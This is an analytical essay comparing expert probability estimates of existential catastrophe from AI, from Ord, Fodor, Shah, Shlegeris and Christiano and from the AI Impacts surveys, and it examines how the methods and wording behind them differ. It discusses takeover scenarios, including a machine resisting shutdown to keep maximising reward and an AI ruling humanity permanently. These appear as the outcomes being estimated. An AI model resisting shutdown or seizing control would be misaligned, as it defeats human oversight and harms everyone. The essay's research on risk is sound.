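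Fodor argued that intelligence alone is not enough to gain power. Human intelligence has hardly changed in 10,000 years, while human power has grown enormously through cooperation and accumulated knowledge. He thought Ord's examples of Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan supported this view, because none was among the greatest minds of his generation and all three rose by winning loyalty and taking over existing structures. Fodor thought a machine without a body would find that hard. Shah saw no reason why an AI couldn't deal with people through a laptop screen, as people were doing during the pandemic. He also said future machines might surpass people in whatever quality does let someone dominate the world.

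Fodor pointed out that Ord's machine resists being switched off because it maximises a reward. People often settle for something good enough or act from habit, and a machine might do the same. Shah accepted this criticism but thought Russell had a better argument for Ord's conclusion. Fodor also expected researchers to copy a human brain in software before they built general AI another way, and he thought they could teach the copy values much as parents teach children. That forecast now looks wrong, since language models are far ahead of brain emulation.

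Fodor and Shah disagreed most about the last step. Fodor argued that a machine able to make its own decisions might change its goals over time, as people do, so its rule need not be permanent. Shah gave less than a 1% chance that a machine hostile enough to subjugate humanity would later change in humanity's favour. This disagreement accounts for a factor of ten in the gap between Fodor's 0.05% and Shah's 1.2%. Shah seems right, because by this step the machine has both the power to rule and a reason to, and Fodor argues only that its goals could change.

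### How long chains lower the total

Fodor reached his numbers by judging each of the last three steps "unlikely" and taking that to mean 10%. At 20%, his total would have been 0.4%, and at 30%, about 1.4%. He warned readers not to take the figures very seriously.

People who are asked for a series of probabilities tend to give a moderate number for each, even when a step is almost certain given the ones before it, so each extra step lowers the combined probability. Fodor applied the same method to engineered pandemics, using five steps, and got 0.0002%, more than 10,000 times lower than Ord's estimate.

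Fodor also treated his steps as roughly independent. As with Christiano's saving throws, the total is higher if the steps tend to happen together. If an AI with a reason to take over would nearly always also keep control, the combined probability of the last two steps is nearly 10% instead of 1%, and Fodor's total rises from 0.05% to nearly 0.5%.

An estimate built from a chain of steps also covers only the scenario those steps describe. Aird notes that Fodor's estimate leaves out misuse of AI and the risks from competition between powerful AI systems. Shah's second calculation has the same number of steps as his first but gives a result more than six times as high, because he no longer required a single system to overpower everybody.

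None of this shows that Ord's shorter calculation is more accurate, since his 20% has to cover everything in Fodor's last three steps. Fodor's method at least let Shah show exactly where he disagreed.

### Shlegeris's 50%

In *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, an April 2020 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, host Lucas Perry asked Shah and Shlegeris for the probability of existential risk from AI. Shah said 5% and Shlegeris said 50%. Neither gave an end date.

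Shlegeris attributed the gap to three disagreements with Shah. He thought a fast takeoff was more likely, expected the technical problem to be harder, and had less faith in people's ability to coordinate. He added that he hadn't redone his numbers since changing his mind about many of the inputs.

They used Christiano's definition of a gradual takeoff, in which the world economy doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. The economy was then doubling about every 20 years, so a gradual takeoff would make the world visibly strange before anyone had human-level AI. Shlegeris gave a gradual takeoff a 70% chance. Shah gave it 95% if general AI came within a couple of decades, and less if it came later. Progress so far had come largely from applying fairly simple ideas to more data and computing power, and both men thought this favoured a gradual takeoff. But Shlegeris wondered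 whether the growing number of very talented young people in the field might produce the kind of sudden breakthrough that money alone hadn't.

Shlegeris saw a 30% chance that good "competitive" alignment techniques would exist by the time they were needed. A technique is competitive if it adds so little to the cost of building an AI that any developer could use it. He expected things to go reasonably well with such techniques, but thought the chance of doom was very high without them, even with a gradual takeoff.

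Shah didn't disagree much about the 30%, saying first that it might be his own median and then that it seemed a bit high. Yet his estimate of the risk was a tenth of Shlegeris's, so they must have disagreed about what happens without such techniques. If Shlegeris put the risk at 5% with competitive techniques, his 50% total implies a risk of about 69% without them (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.69 = 0.5). Shah's 5% total implies a risk of at most about 7% without them (0.05 ÷ 0.7), even if competitive techniques removed the danger completely. These figures are rough, because both men were improvising and Shah's 5% assumed a gradual takeoff, but the difference is too large to be due to rounding.

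Shlegeris came to the same view during the conversation. He said takeoff speed wasn't an enormous crux for him, and that the main disagreement might be about coordination and incentives. Shah still expected, as he had told AI Impacts, that early failures and developers' own self-preservation would make them slow down and pay for safety. MacAskill makes much the same argument from self-interest. Shlegeris doubted that people would coordinate that well.

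Shah also thought that testing safety techniques on weaker systems first would add a lot of safety. Shlegeris replied that it might not help with the most important parts. He thought some safety problems would appear in an AI as capable as a human but not in one about as capable as a dog, so developers couldn't test their solutions in advance. When Wiblin interviewed Shah in December 2025, Shah was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and still expected people to see problems coming.

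### Facts, priors and scope

Some of these disagreements are about facts that people can investigate. Fodor listed weaknesses of deep learning, such as its need for huge datasets and its failure to generalise, and said that real tasks often have no clear measure of success. Shah answered that game-playing systems had already overcome most of the obstacles Fodor saw in moving from Atari games to the real world. In 2023 Shah added that systems like ChatGPT had dealt with the lack of a clear measure. Such progress can't change Fodor's estimate much, because even certainty that people would build general AI would only have doubled it, to 0.1%.

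The dispute about coordination is also partly about facts. Shah took some comfort from biotechnology's safety record. Laboratories had studied dangerous pathogens for decades, and some governments had built biological weapons, but the worst accident he knew of, an anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, had killed about 100 people. He said evidence that COVID-19 came from a laboratory would change his mind significantly. He also acknowledged that the record might mean little, because anthrax doesn't spread easily between people and may never have been able to cause a global catastrophe.

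Ord and MacAskill agreed about how old humanity is and roughly how many people have lived, so their argument over the hinge of history was about priors. Much of the disagreement about weak arguments was also about priors. Shah said on the podcast that the field still lacked good, robust arguments for AI risk, and a commenter who broadly agreed with him about Fodor's review wrote that no online source made the case satisfactorily. MacAskill had the same complaint, but he concluded that he should stay close to a low prior, while Shah and the commenter remained worried and wanted somebody to write better arguments.

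Differences in scope explain less of the disagreement than they seem to. MacAskill's 1% covers every cause, so his figure for AI alone must be lower, which puts him even further from Ord. Shlegeris set no end date, but he gave about an even chance of advanced AI by 2040, so most of his 50% presumably falls within the hundred years Ord's estimate covers. Scope matters most for Fodor, who considered only one route to disaster. If other routes were as likely as Ord's estimate suggests, they could add far more to the total than the 0.05% Fodor calculated.

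## What the estimates have in common and where they differ

The ten estimates below date from February 2015 to May 2020. Those from Metaculus and MacAskill cover every cause of disaster, and the other eight cover only AI.

| Date | Source | Figure | Outcome | Horizon | Condition | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | 0–10% | Infinite impact | 100 years | None | Guesses by interested experts |
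| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 5% (median) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect | None | HLMI exists | Researchers' opinions, without reasons |
| 2017 | 80,000 Hours | 1–10% | "Serious catastrophe" | 100 years | None | Conversations with experts |
| 2019 | Metaculus | 1% (median) | Extinction from any cause | By 2100 | None | Users' forecasts |
| 2019 | Christiano | 10% | Loss of expected value from failed alignment | None | None stated | A low prior and several chances of rescue |
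| 2019 | Shah | 10% | Extinction by AI whose goals conflict with ours | None | No further work by longtermists | Gradual progress with early warnings |
| January 2020 | MacAskill | 1% | Existential catastrophe from any cause | This century | None | Past experience, self-interest, weak arguments for AI risk |
| March 2020 | Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years | None, but allows for the response he expects | 50% chance of such AI, 20% chance of then losing control |
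| April 2020 | Shlegeris | 50% | Existential catastrophe from AI | None | None | A hard technical problem and poor coordination |
| May 2020 | Fodor | 0.05% | One AI kills everyone or rules permanently | 100 years | None | Product of four steps |

10% appears in five rows and means something different in each. For Pamlin and Armstrong and for 80,000 Hours, it is the top of a range, and the two ranges cover different outcomes. Christiano's 10% is a loss of value, Shah's leaves out future work by longtermists, and Ord's includes the efforts he expects people to make.

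People with similar views can also publish very different numbers. Shah remarked that his and MacAskill's estimates seemed far apart, but that they agreed about most of the considerations and differed mainly in how they combined them. He expected to have more in common with MacAskill than with a randomly chosen safety researcher who, like him, gave a 90% chance of safety.

### Aird's database

Michael Aird, then working with the research group Convergence Analysis, collected most of these figures in a database in April 2020. He had noticed that many people concerned about existential risk relied on a single source, the informal survey from the 2008 Oxford conference, which had influenced his own change of career. He expected people to rely on Ord's table in the same way for perhaps another dozen years. By May his database listed nine estimates for AI, from Fodor's 0.05% to Shlegeris's 50%.

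Aird warns that most estimates within a category don't measure exactly the same thing, and that he may have misread some of them. Aird made separate sheets for conditional and unconditional estimates, but the 2016 survey's 5% is on the sheet meant mainly for unconditional ones, although respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. A reader who compares it with Ord's 10% in the same column may conclude that Ord was twice as worried as the researchers surveyed.

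The same sheet averages estimates of existential risk from all causes. Converted to a period of one century, the eight estimates have a mean of 18.2% and a median of 17.6%, both close to Ord's one in six. This only weakly supports Ord's estimate, because it is one of the two middle values that determine the median. The mean also includes an estimate of about 51% from Martin Rees, who was writing about the fall of present civilisation. Without his estimate, the mean is 13.5%.

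### Converting the survey's 5%

The survey's 5% can be compared with Ord's 20% because both are conditional on people building the AI. Multiplying either figure by the chance that people build it this century gives an unconditional estimate. The table does this with chances of 50% (Ord's figure), 75% (which Todd took from the survey) and 90%. Fodor's row uses the 0.1% that his last three steps imply.

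| Source | Risk if people build the AI | With a 50% chance of building it | With a 75% chance | With a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 20% | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Grace and colleagues | 5% | 2.5% | 3.75% | 4.5% |
| Fodor | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.075% | 0.09% |

Ord's figure is four times the survey's in every column. Shah compared his own 5%, which took into account work by longtermists, with Ord's 20%, and thought a fourfold gap was small for such an uncertain subject. His later revision to 9% narrowed the gap to about twofold.

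The converted survey figure is only an illustration, partly because the 5% has no end date. The calculation also multiplies two medians. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, point out that this can give a very different answer from the median of respondents' own estimates for the whole sequence.

Three hypothetical researchers put the chance of HLMI this century at 10%, 50% and 90%. Their answers for an extremely bad outcome are 1%, 5% and 20%, in some order. The medians are 50% and 5%, so their product is 2.5% however the answers are paired. The table shows two possible pairings.

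| Chance of HLMI | Risk, first pairing | Combined | Risk, second pairing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 5% | 4.5% |

The median combined estimate is 0.9% with the first pairing and 4.5% with the second. The two published medians are not enough to tell which is closer to the truth. To find out, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions and multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

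### The effect of shorter timelines

Ord's published 10% and the 18% in the last column reflect the same level of danger from such AI if people build it. The 10% is lower only because he thought they might well not build it within a hundred years.

Earlier arrival alone should not change estimates that assume the machine exists, such as the survey's 5%, the 18% from Müller and Bostrom's poll, and the 25% that Baum and colleagues calculated from the dispute between Bostrom and Goertzel. The estimates from Christiano, Shah and Shlegeris have no end date, so earlier arrival doesn't bring more of the danger into the period they cover. The figures from Pamlin and Armstrong, 80,000 Hours, Ord and Fodor should rise, along with any AI forecast that stops at 2100.

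This holds only if the date of arrival does not affect how dangerous the machine is. If it comes early, people may have less time to prepare. Christiano said his 10% would be higher in that case, while Shah thought that assuming arrival this century would raise his figure only very slightly. If Ord's first factor rose to 90% and his second rose from 20% to 25%, his estimate would be 22.5%. If alignment turned out easier than he feared and the second factor fell to 11% instead, his estimate would return to about 10%, even though both factors had changed.

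Small changes in a forecast date also affect an estimate for a whole century much less than one for the next decade. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord said that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, which is compatible with a 90% chance that it arrives by 2120.

### How independent the estimates are

Averaging many people's guesses can work well because individual errors tend to cancel. But the errors must be largely independent, and Beard and colleagues doubt that even an anonymous online survey would achieve that in such a close-knit field.

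Many of the people who gave estimates had links to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ord worked there, as did Owain Evans, who helped to run the 2016 survey. Ord advised on the 2012–13 poll and on Pamlin and Armstrong's report, and he later cited the 2016 survey. MacAskill had once deferred to him, and Shah had discussed with him in person how to word such estimates. Beard and colleagues wrote their review mostly from Cambridge, but they too thanked Ord, for suggestions about prediction markets.

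A simple formula shows how much shared errors can matter. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and each pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, five estimates provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones (5 ÷ 3), and a thousand provide slightly less than two would. Nobody has measured the correlation among these estimators, and their answers concern different outcomes, so the formula can't determine how much information the cluster near 10% provides. But it does show why another estimate from the same circle adds less than it seems to.

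The 2016 survey is the best evidence from outside that circle, since it had hundreds of respondents and most did not work on AI risk. But it followed the Oxford poll in asking people to divide 100% among five outcomes, so any bias in that format would affect both.

Fodor wrote his *Critical review of The Precipice* in response to Ord's estimates and arrived at a much lower figure for the risk from AI. But both started from a 50% chance that people would build advanced AI. Ord had based that 50% partly on expert opinion, so a mistake in the experts' timelines could have skewed both results in the same direction.

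In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird says that if other careful estimates turned out to resemble Ord's, they might support his figures, or they might be close to his because people had already seen them. He adds that just learning Ord's views changed his own considerably, so he wants people to publish their "independent impressions", meaning what they would believe if they set other people's opinions aside. Shah's 10% was an attempt at this, though he had spent years among people who discussed the same arguments.

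### The review by Beard, Rowe and Fox

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards. They found that 45% of them, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Even the fault tree by Baum and colleagues was in this group, because its inputs were guesses.

The review rates each method on four points: how rigorously it uses the available evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are. The table gives the ratings for methods that resemble the cases here. The review doesn't cover Christiano or Ord, but their estimates fit its description of individual opinion.

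| Method | Example | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual opinion | Christiano, Ord | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Grace and colleagues | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Prediction market | Metaculus | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Fault tree | Baum and colleagues | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured questioning of experts | Delphi technique | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

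Beard and colleagues call these ratings informal. They praise the 2016 survey because, unlike many other polls, it paid attention to who took part and how uncertain the results were. They are more critical of Pamlin and Armstrong, whose report describes an elaborate process for choosing the risks but no transparent method for estimating the probabilities.

Some of their criticisms would be easy to act on. A few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, but few people who publish such estimates say they have had any. Many also give an exact number with vague warnings instead of a range. Beard and colleagues attribute this mainly to reputation, because experts who admit uncertainty may look less credible and those who set out each step make their mistakes easier to find. Fodor did set out his steps, and Shah promptly disputed them.

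For AI, Beard and colleagues recommend structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. After each round an organiser circulates the answers and reasons anonymously, and the experts may revise their estimates. By 2020 nobody had used the technique to put a probability on existential risk. Its drawbacks include pressure to agree, and the choice of panel can determine the result. A panel drawn from the people in the first table would also start with much the same arguments they had discussed for years.

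Baum replied that easier methods tend to produce worse results. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, agree that this trade-off exists but argue that the field could easily improve both the ease of its methods and the quality of their results.

In their review, Beard and colleagues generally treat a risk estimate as assuming that people keep working on the problem about as much as they do now. Under that assumption, Ord's one in ten would seem to leave out extra effort, but he had already counted it.

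### Anchoring and the case for publishing numbers

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, even if it was a poor guess. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, a former believer lists anchoring on unjustified probability estimates as one of three causes of that belief, along with misleading language and a flattering sense of one's own importance. The writer then suggests that AI safety work may have less than a 10^−50 chance of being effective, a far more extreme number, and supports it with what the writer calls a very rough draft.

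A number can also lose its original meaning as people repeat it. In *Current estimates for likelihood of x-risk*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum explains why they tell people that humanity has about a 10% chance of going extinct within a century. One source was the 19% median from the 2008 conference. Another was the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, which assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999^100). But the 0.1% was a modelling assumption that helped set how heavily the report discounted the future, and Aird leaves it out of his database because nobody meant it as an estimate. The contributor conceded that their best support was an informal survey from a conference.

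In an earlier working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (2018), Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses for such numbers. Predicting a disaster, for example to work out the benefit of preventing it, requires an accurate probability. Setting priorities may require only knowing which of two disasters is more likely. Getting different groups to cooperate can require even less, perhaps just a lower limit that everyone accepts. A number good enough for cooperation can do harm in a cost-benefit calculation, and Rowe and Beard warn that an overconfident estimate may lead to worse decisions than having no estimate.

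They also observe that policymakers and journalists tend to reduce a range to its midpoint or one of its ends. For example, a later dataset that draws on Aird's database enters Pamlin and Armstrong's 0–10% as 5%.

Withholding numbers has drawbacks too. Pamlin and Armstrong feared that people would treat an unquantified risk as zero, and Ord thought that "serious risk" could mean almost anything. Aird responded to anchoring by publishing more estimates, so that no single one would dominate. He also offered a blank version of his spreadsheet for people who wanted to record their own figures before seeing anyone else's. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* he was unsure whether a collection of estimates would help, but thought it would probably make people copy each other's opinions less.

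This seems the better policy, provided that the list includes each figure's outcome, time horizon and condition. It only works if the estimates differ for good reasons, because ten estimates all derived from one would anchor readers more strongly to the original figure.

There is little direct evidence of anchoring. Shah said his guesses about the effect of more safety work depended heavily on his initial estimate of one in ten, so he was anchored to his own earlier number. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers a later survey with unusually high answers. Someone suggested in the comments that respondents had followed a forum discussion and been influenced by it. This is plausible, but it was offered only as a possible explanation.

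### AlphaGo and GPT-2

None of the estimators attributed a change in their figure to AlphaGo or GPT-2. Hardly any estimates from before and after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 can be compared. Pamlin and Armstrong published a year before the victory, and Grace and colleagues began their survey less than two months after it, but they asked different people a different question. 80,000 Hours gave no probability in April 2016 and published its first figure, a range, in 2017.

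Two sets of estimates include figures from both before and after GPT-2's release in February 2019. Ord put the risk from AI at about 10% in 2018 and again in 2020. The survey median for an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, though mostly different people answered the second time. Christiano and Shah gave their figures about six months after GPT-2's release and didn't compare them with what they believed before it.

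In the pages of his book reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord cites AlphaZero and a program that learned dozens of Atari games, but does not name AlphaGo or GPT-2.

The new programs may have influenced Ord even though his figure stayed the same. He may have expected progress of this kind when he gave his estimate in 2018, in which case GPT-2 would have given him little reason to change it.

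## How later revisions used these figures as a baseline

AI improved quickly after 2020, and people wanted to know whether estimates of catastrophe had risen too. AI Impacts asked new groups of researchers the 2016 survey question, while Christiano, Shah and Ord revisited their own estimates. Because most respondents to the repeated surveys were new, the results can show that researchers' answers changed as a group, but not that any individual changed their mind. A second estimate from the same person can show that, but only if it measures the same thing as the first.

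### The 2016 question, asked again

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. According to its *FAQ*, it has kept the questions almost identical so that it can measure changes. In 2022 it again wrote to authors from NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people (17%) responded. In 2023 it added four more conferences and journals, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that authors from the new venues held similar opinions to the others.

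Respondents again divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The original paper gave no mean for 2016, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported a mean of 9%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the outcome question | 355 | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean for "extremely bad" | 9% | 14% | 9% |
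| Median for "extremely good" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% chance of HLMI by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability for "extremely bad" stayed the same, but the median for "extremely good" halved. The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority rose from 49% to 69%. AI Impacts reported in March 2023 that the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 50% had risen from 3% to 9%.

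The 2023 survey also eases a doubt about the first one, which somewhat under-represented senior researchers. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was.

### Why the median did not move

The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although respondents were clearly more worried in 2022. That year, 25% of respondents gave such an outcome no chance and 48% gave it at least 10%. If another two or three in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. In 2023, 58% gave at least 5% but only 38% gave at least 10%, so it would have taken a much larger shift to raise the median to 10%.

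The most worried respondents affected the mean much more than the median. The 9% who answered 50% or more in 2022 account for at least 4.5 of the mean's 14 percentage points. If they had answered 10% instead, the mean would have been about 10% or lower and the median would have stayed at 5%.

Shorter timelines had no direct effect on the median because the question assumes that HLMI exists. They only mean that respondents expected any danger to come sooner.

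Wording does not explain the move to 2047. As in 2016, respondents asked for the probability by a given year gave later forecasts than those asked for a year. But even the later group expected a 50% chance within 34 years, sooner than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast. The forecasts for narrower tasks are harder to reconcile with such a large shift. Between 2022 and 2023, the dates for 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, the newer dates were later. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the change in the HLMI date may partly reflect the impression it made.

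In 2022, AI Impacts also recontacted people who had answered in 2016 or 2019. Comparing their old and new answers would have been the best way to detect whether they had changed their minds, but the summary of the 2022 results gives no separate figures for them.

### What other wordings revealed

In 2016, Grace and colleagues used only one wording of the outcome question. In the later surveys, AI Impacts also asked random groups of respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Grace, Stewart and colleagues' 2024 preprint gives the results for three versions, which the table shows alongside the original question.

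| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad" | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean for the original question fell by five points between 2022 and 2023, but the means for the two direct questions about extinction barely changed. Only 149 and 162 people answered the direct questions in 2022, so sampling noise could hide a small change, but probably not a five-point drop. The fall in the original question's mean therefore doesn't show that researchers had become much less worried.

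Extinction is one kind of extremely bad outcome, so its probability should not be higher than that of the whole category. But in 2023 the mean estimate was 16.2% for extinction and 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes. One possible explanation is that people give the worst outcome a lower probability when they must divide 100% among five outcomes than when they can write any number, which would have lowered the mean for "extremely bad".

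Respondents also gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control than to extinction through AI in general, which includes it. AI Impacts suggested in 2022 that this could be chance, or that people find a more specific story more plausible because it is easier to picture. The same gap appeared in 2023 with 661 and 1,321 respondents, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The version with a 100-year limit is the closest match to Ord's question in any of these surveys. It covers the same period, doesn't assume that people build HLMI, and counts permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer was half of Ord's one in ten, but the mean was nearly one and a half times his figure, so whether researchers were less worried than Ord depends on which average is used. The question also covered disasters from misuse, which Ord may have left out.

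A larger change in wording might still have changed the answers substantially. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of very unlikely events gave far lower estimates. Grace and colleagues doubted that AI researchers would react as strongly, partly because those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

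AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk's question in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). They were still unpublished the following spring, when the creator of a market about them on the prediction site Manifold postponed its deadline. Traders put the chance that the new median would exceed 5% at 69%. One automated account bet against it, arguing that people write 5% when they mean "small but not negligible". In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still relied on the 2023 survey for researchers' timelines, although AI had changed enormously since then.

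### Christiano's 10%, 10–20% and 22%

Christiano's best-known figures look like steadily growing alarm, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 10% | Loss of expected value from failing to align AI |
| December 2021 | 10–20% | Loss of expected value from failing to align AI |
| 2023 | 22% | Chance of an AI takeover |
| 2023 | 15% | Chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build |
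| 2023 | 46% | Chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future within ten years of building powerful AI |

In December 2021 Christiano told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that the risk of failing to align AI made the future perhaps "10% or 20% worse" in expectation. He clarified that this figure didn't assume alignment had failed, and that if people failed as badly as possible, the loss would be close to 100%. His 2019 estimate of the same quantity was 10%, the bottom of the new range, which suggests a modest increase at most.

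Christiano had given a reason for more pessimism earlier that year in *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session. He had thought there was a moderate chance that people would show exceptional competence once a problem was very costly and had everyone's attention, but he judged the response to COVID-19 to be only "par for the course". He therefore thought it more likely that AI would go wrong slowly, with everyone watching and complaining but nobody able to do much about it. He had raised his total probability of doom but hadn't worked out by how much.

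This bears directly on two of the ways of avoiding disaster that Christiano listed in 2019, coping with the problem by trial and error and declining to build dangerous machines. In the earlier illustration, each had a 50% chance of working and the chance of disaster was 11%. If the pandemic lowered both to 40%, the chance of disaster would be 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 16%. Christiano did not make this calculation, but it shows that a fairly small loss of confidence in institutions could move an estimate from 10% to the middle of his later range.

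The 22% from 2023 differs from Paul Christiano's 2019 estimate in both what it measures and its scope. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents his 2023 figures as diagrams. The 22% is the chance that AI takes over, however much value is lost as a result. It includes a 7% chance that the AI people build behaves well but goes on to build a smarter AI that takes over. Christiano excluded such successors in 2019, so the remaining 15%, for systems that humans build themselves, is the better match for his original estimate.

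If such a takeover destroyed two thirds of the future's value, as in the earlier example, a 15% chance of it would match his 10% from 2019. If it destroyed nearly all of that value, the expected loss would be about 15%, the middle of his 2021 range. He could therefore have gone from 10% to 22% without changing his mind.

Christiano also warned that his numbers were rough, with half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days. His estimates also assume realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. He put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at 15% with those efforts and about 50% with none.

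The 46% figure is closest to what Ord calls an existential catastrophe, but it covers anything that goes wrong in the decade after people build powerful AI, including much besides a takeover. Most of the more than fourfold increase from Christiano's "10% doominess" four years earlier comes from the change of question, so comparing the two figures directly would overstate how much more worried he had become.

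### Shah and Ord

Shah's estimate fell from 10% to 5% in 2020 because he counted future work by longtermists, which changed the question he was answering. It then rose to about 9% because he changed his mind.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord repeated his estimate of a one in ten risk from unaligned AI and said that none of his estimates had "moved that far". He thought that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, but that developments in AI had not clearly raised or lowered the risk.

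Ord weighed three developments since the book. AI had moved from game-playing systems to language models, which are not agents by nature, so the scenario he had concentrated on, in which a machine seizes control in pursuit of its goals, no longer directly applied. Language models had also been trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the difficulty was no longer giving systems enough information about human values but getting them to act on those values. But Ord expected that people would be able to turn language models into powerful agents. He was also worried by the race between Microsoft and Google that began in 2023, because he thought the companies' managers understood the danger less well than the laboratories did and would push the laboratories to release risky systems. He was encouraged by how quickly governments had become interested, with a summit in Britain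 and new safety institutes there and in the United States.

Ord said he had rounded his estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten. On a logarithmic scale, anything between about 3% and 32% rounds to one in ten, including the 18% that results from raising the chance of such AI this century to 90%. His talk is therefore good evidence that he hadn't moved to 1% or 50%, but we can't tell from it whether he had moved from 10% to 18%.

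Ord also suggested, more reassuringly, that language models might level off near human ability because they learn from text that humans wrote, and that any further progress might be slower. This has held up poorly in mathematics, where AI has since gone well past that level and produced proofs that the researchers surveyed in 2016 had not expected from machines until about 2059. Ord discussed newer technical developments with 80,000 Hours in 2025 and spoke to Wiblin again in July 2026, but he doesn't appear to have published a new probability.

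### The early figures as reference points

Other people have mostly used the early figures to show that a newer one is high or low. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023), Scott Alexander listed a range of estimates directly after a remark about the risk of human extinction. He gave the median machine learning researcher as 5–10% and Christiano as 10–20%, so Christiano appears to be about twice as worried. But Christiano's range was a loss of expected value from one kind of failure, and the researchers' figures were medians for questions that also covered other causes. If Alexander had used the means from the 2022 survey, the researchers would have been at 14–20% and the difference would have nearly disappeared.

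Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that when the 2023 results came out in January 2024, many headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That was roughly right as a median, since the direct question about extinction or disempowerment also had a median of 5%. But the headlines made researchers sound unanimous when they were very divided. On the outcome question, 42% of respondents answered below 5% and 38% answered 10% or more.

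People treat Ord's table in a similar way. In the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, one reader wrote that he used to defer to Ord but now had far lower estimates of his own. He put the yearly risk of extinction from nuclear war about 840,000 times lower than the risk he attributed to Ord. He was comparing extinction with existential catastrophe, but that mismatch can't plausibly explain such a large gap, and another commenter thought the main problem was that the reader was far too confident in his own model. The mismatch could matter much more for AI, because Ord thinks a takeover might leave many people alive.

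*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) makes a more careful comparison. Before an event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer fell in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%, while AI researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The paper lists several reasons for the gap. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, they picked from bands instead of writing a number, and the question had an added note about AI development being "unimpeded". More than two years of rapid AI progress had also passed. The comparison shows that this audience was very worried, but not how much of the gap is due to AI progress, because the respondents, the answer format and the question wording also differed.

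### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post on X drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", as quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. Nairobi Law Monthly reported that he considered the risk from existing models low but was worried that AI might soon begin to improve itself.

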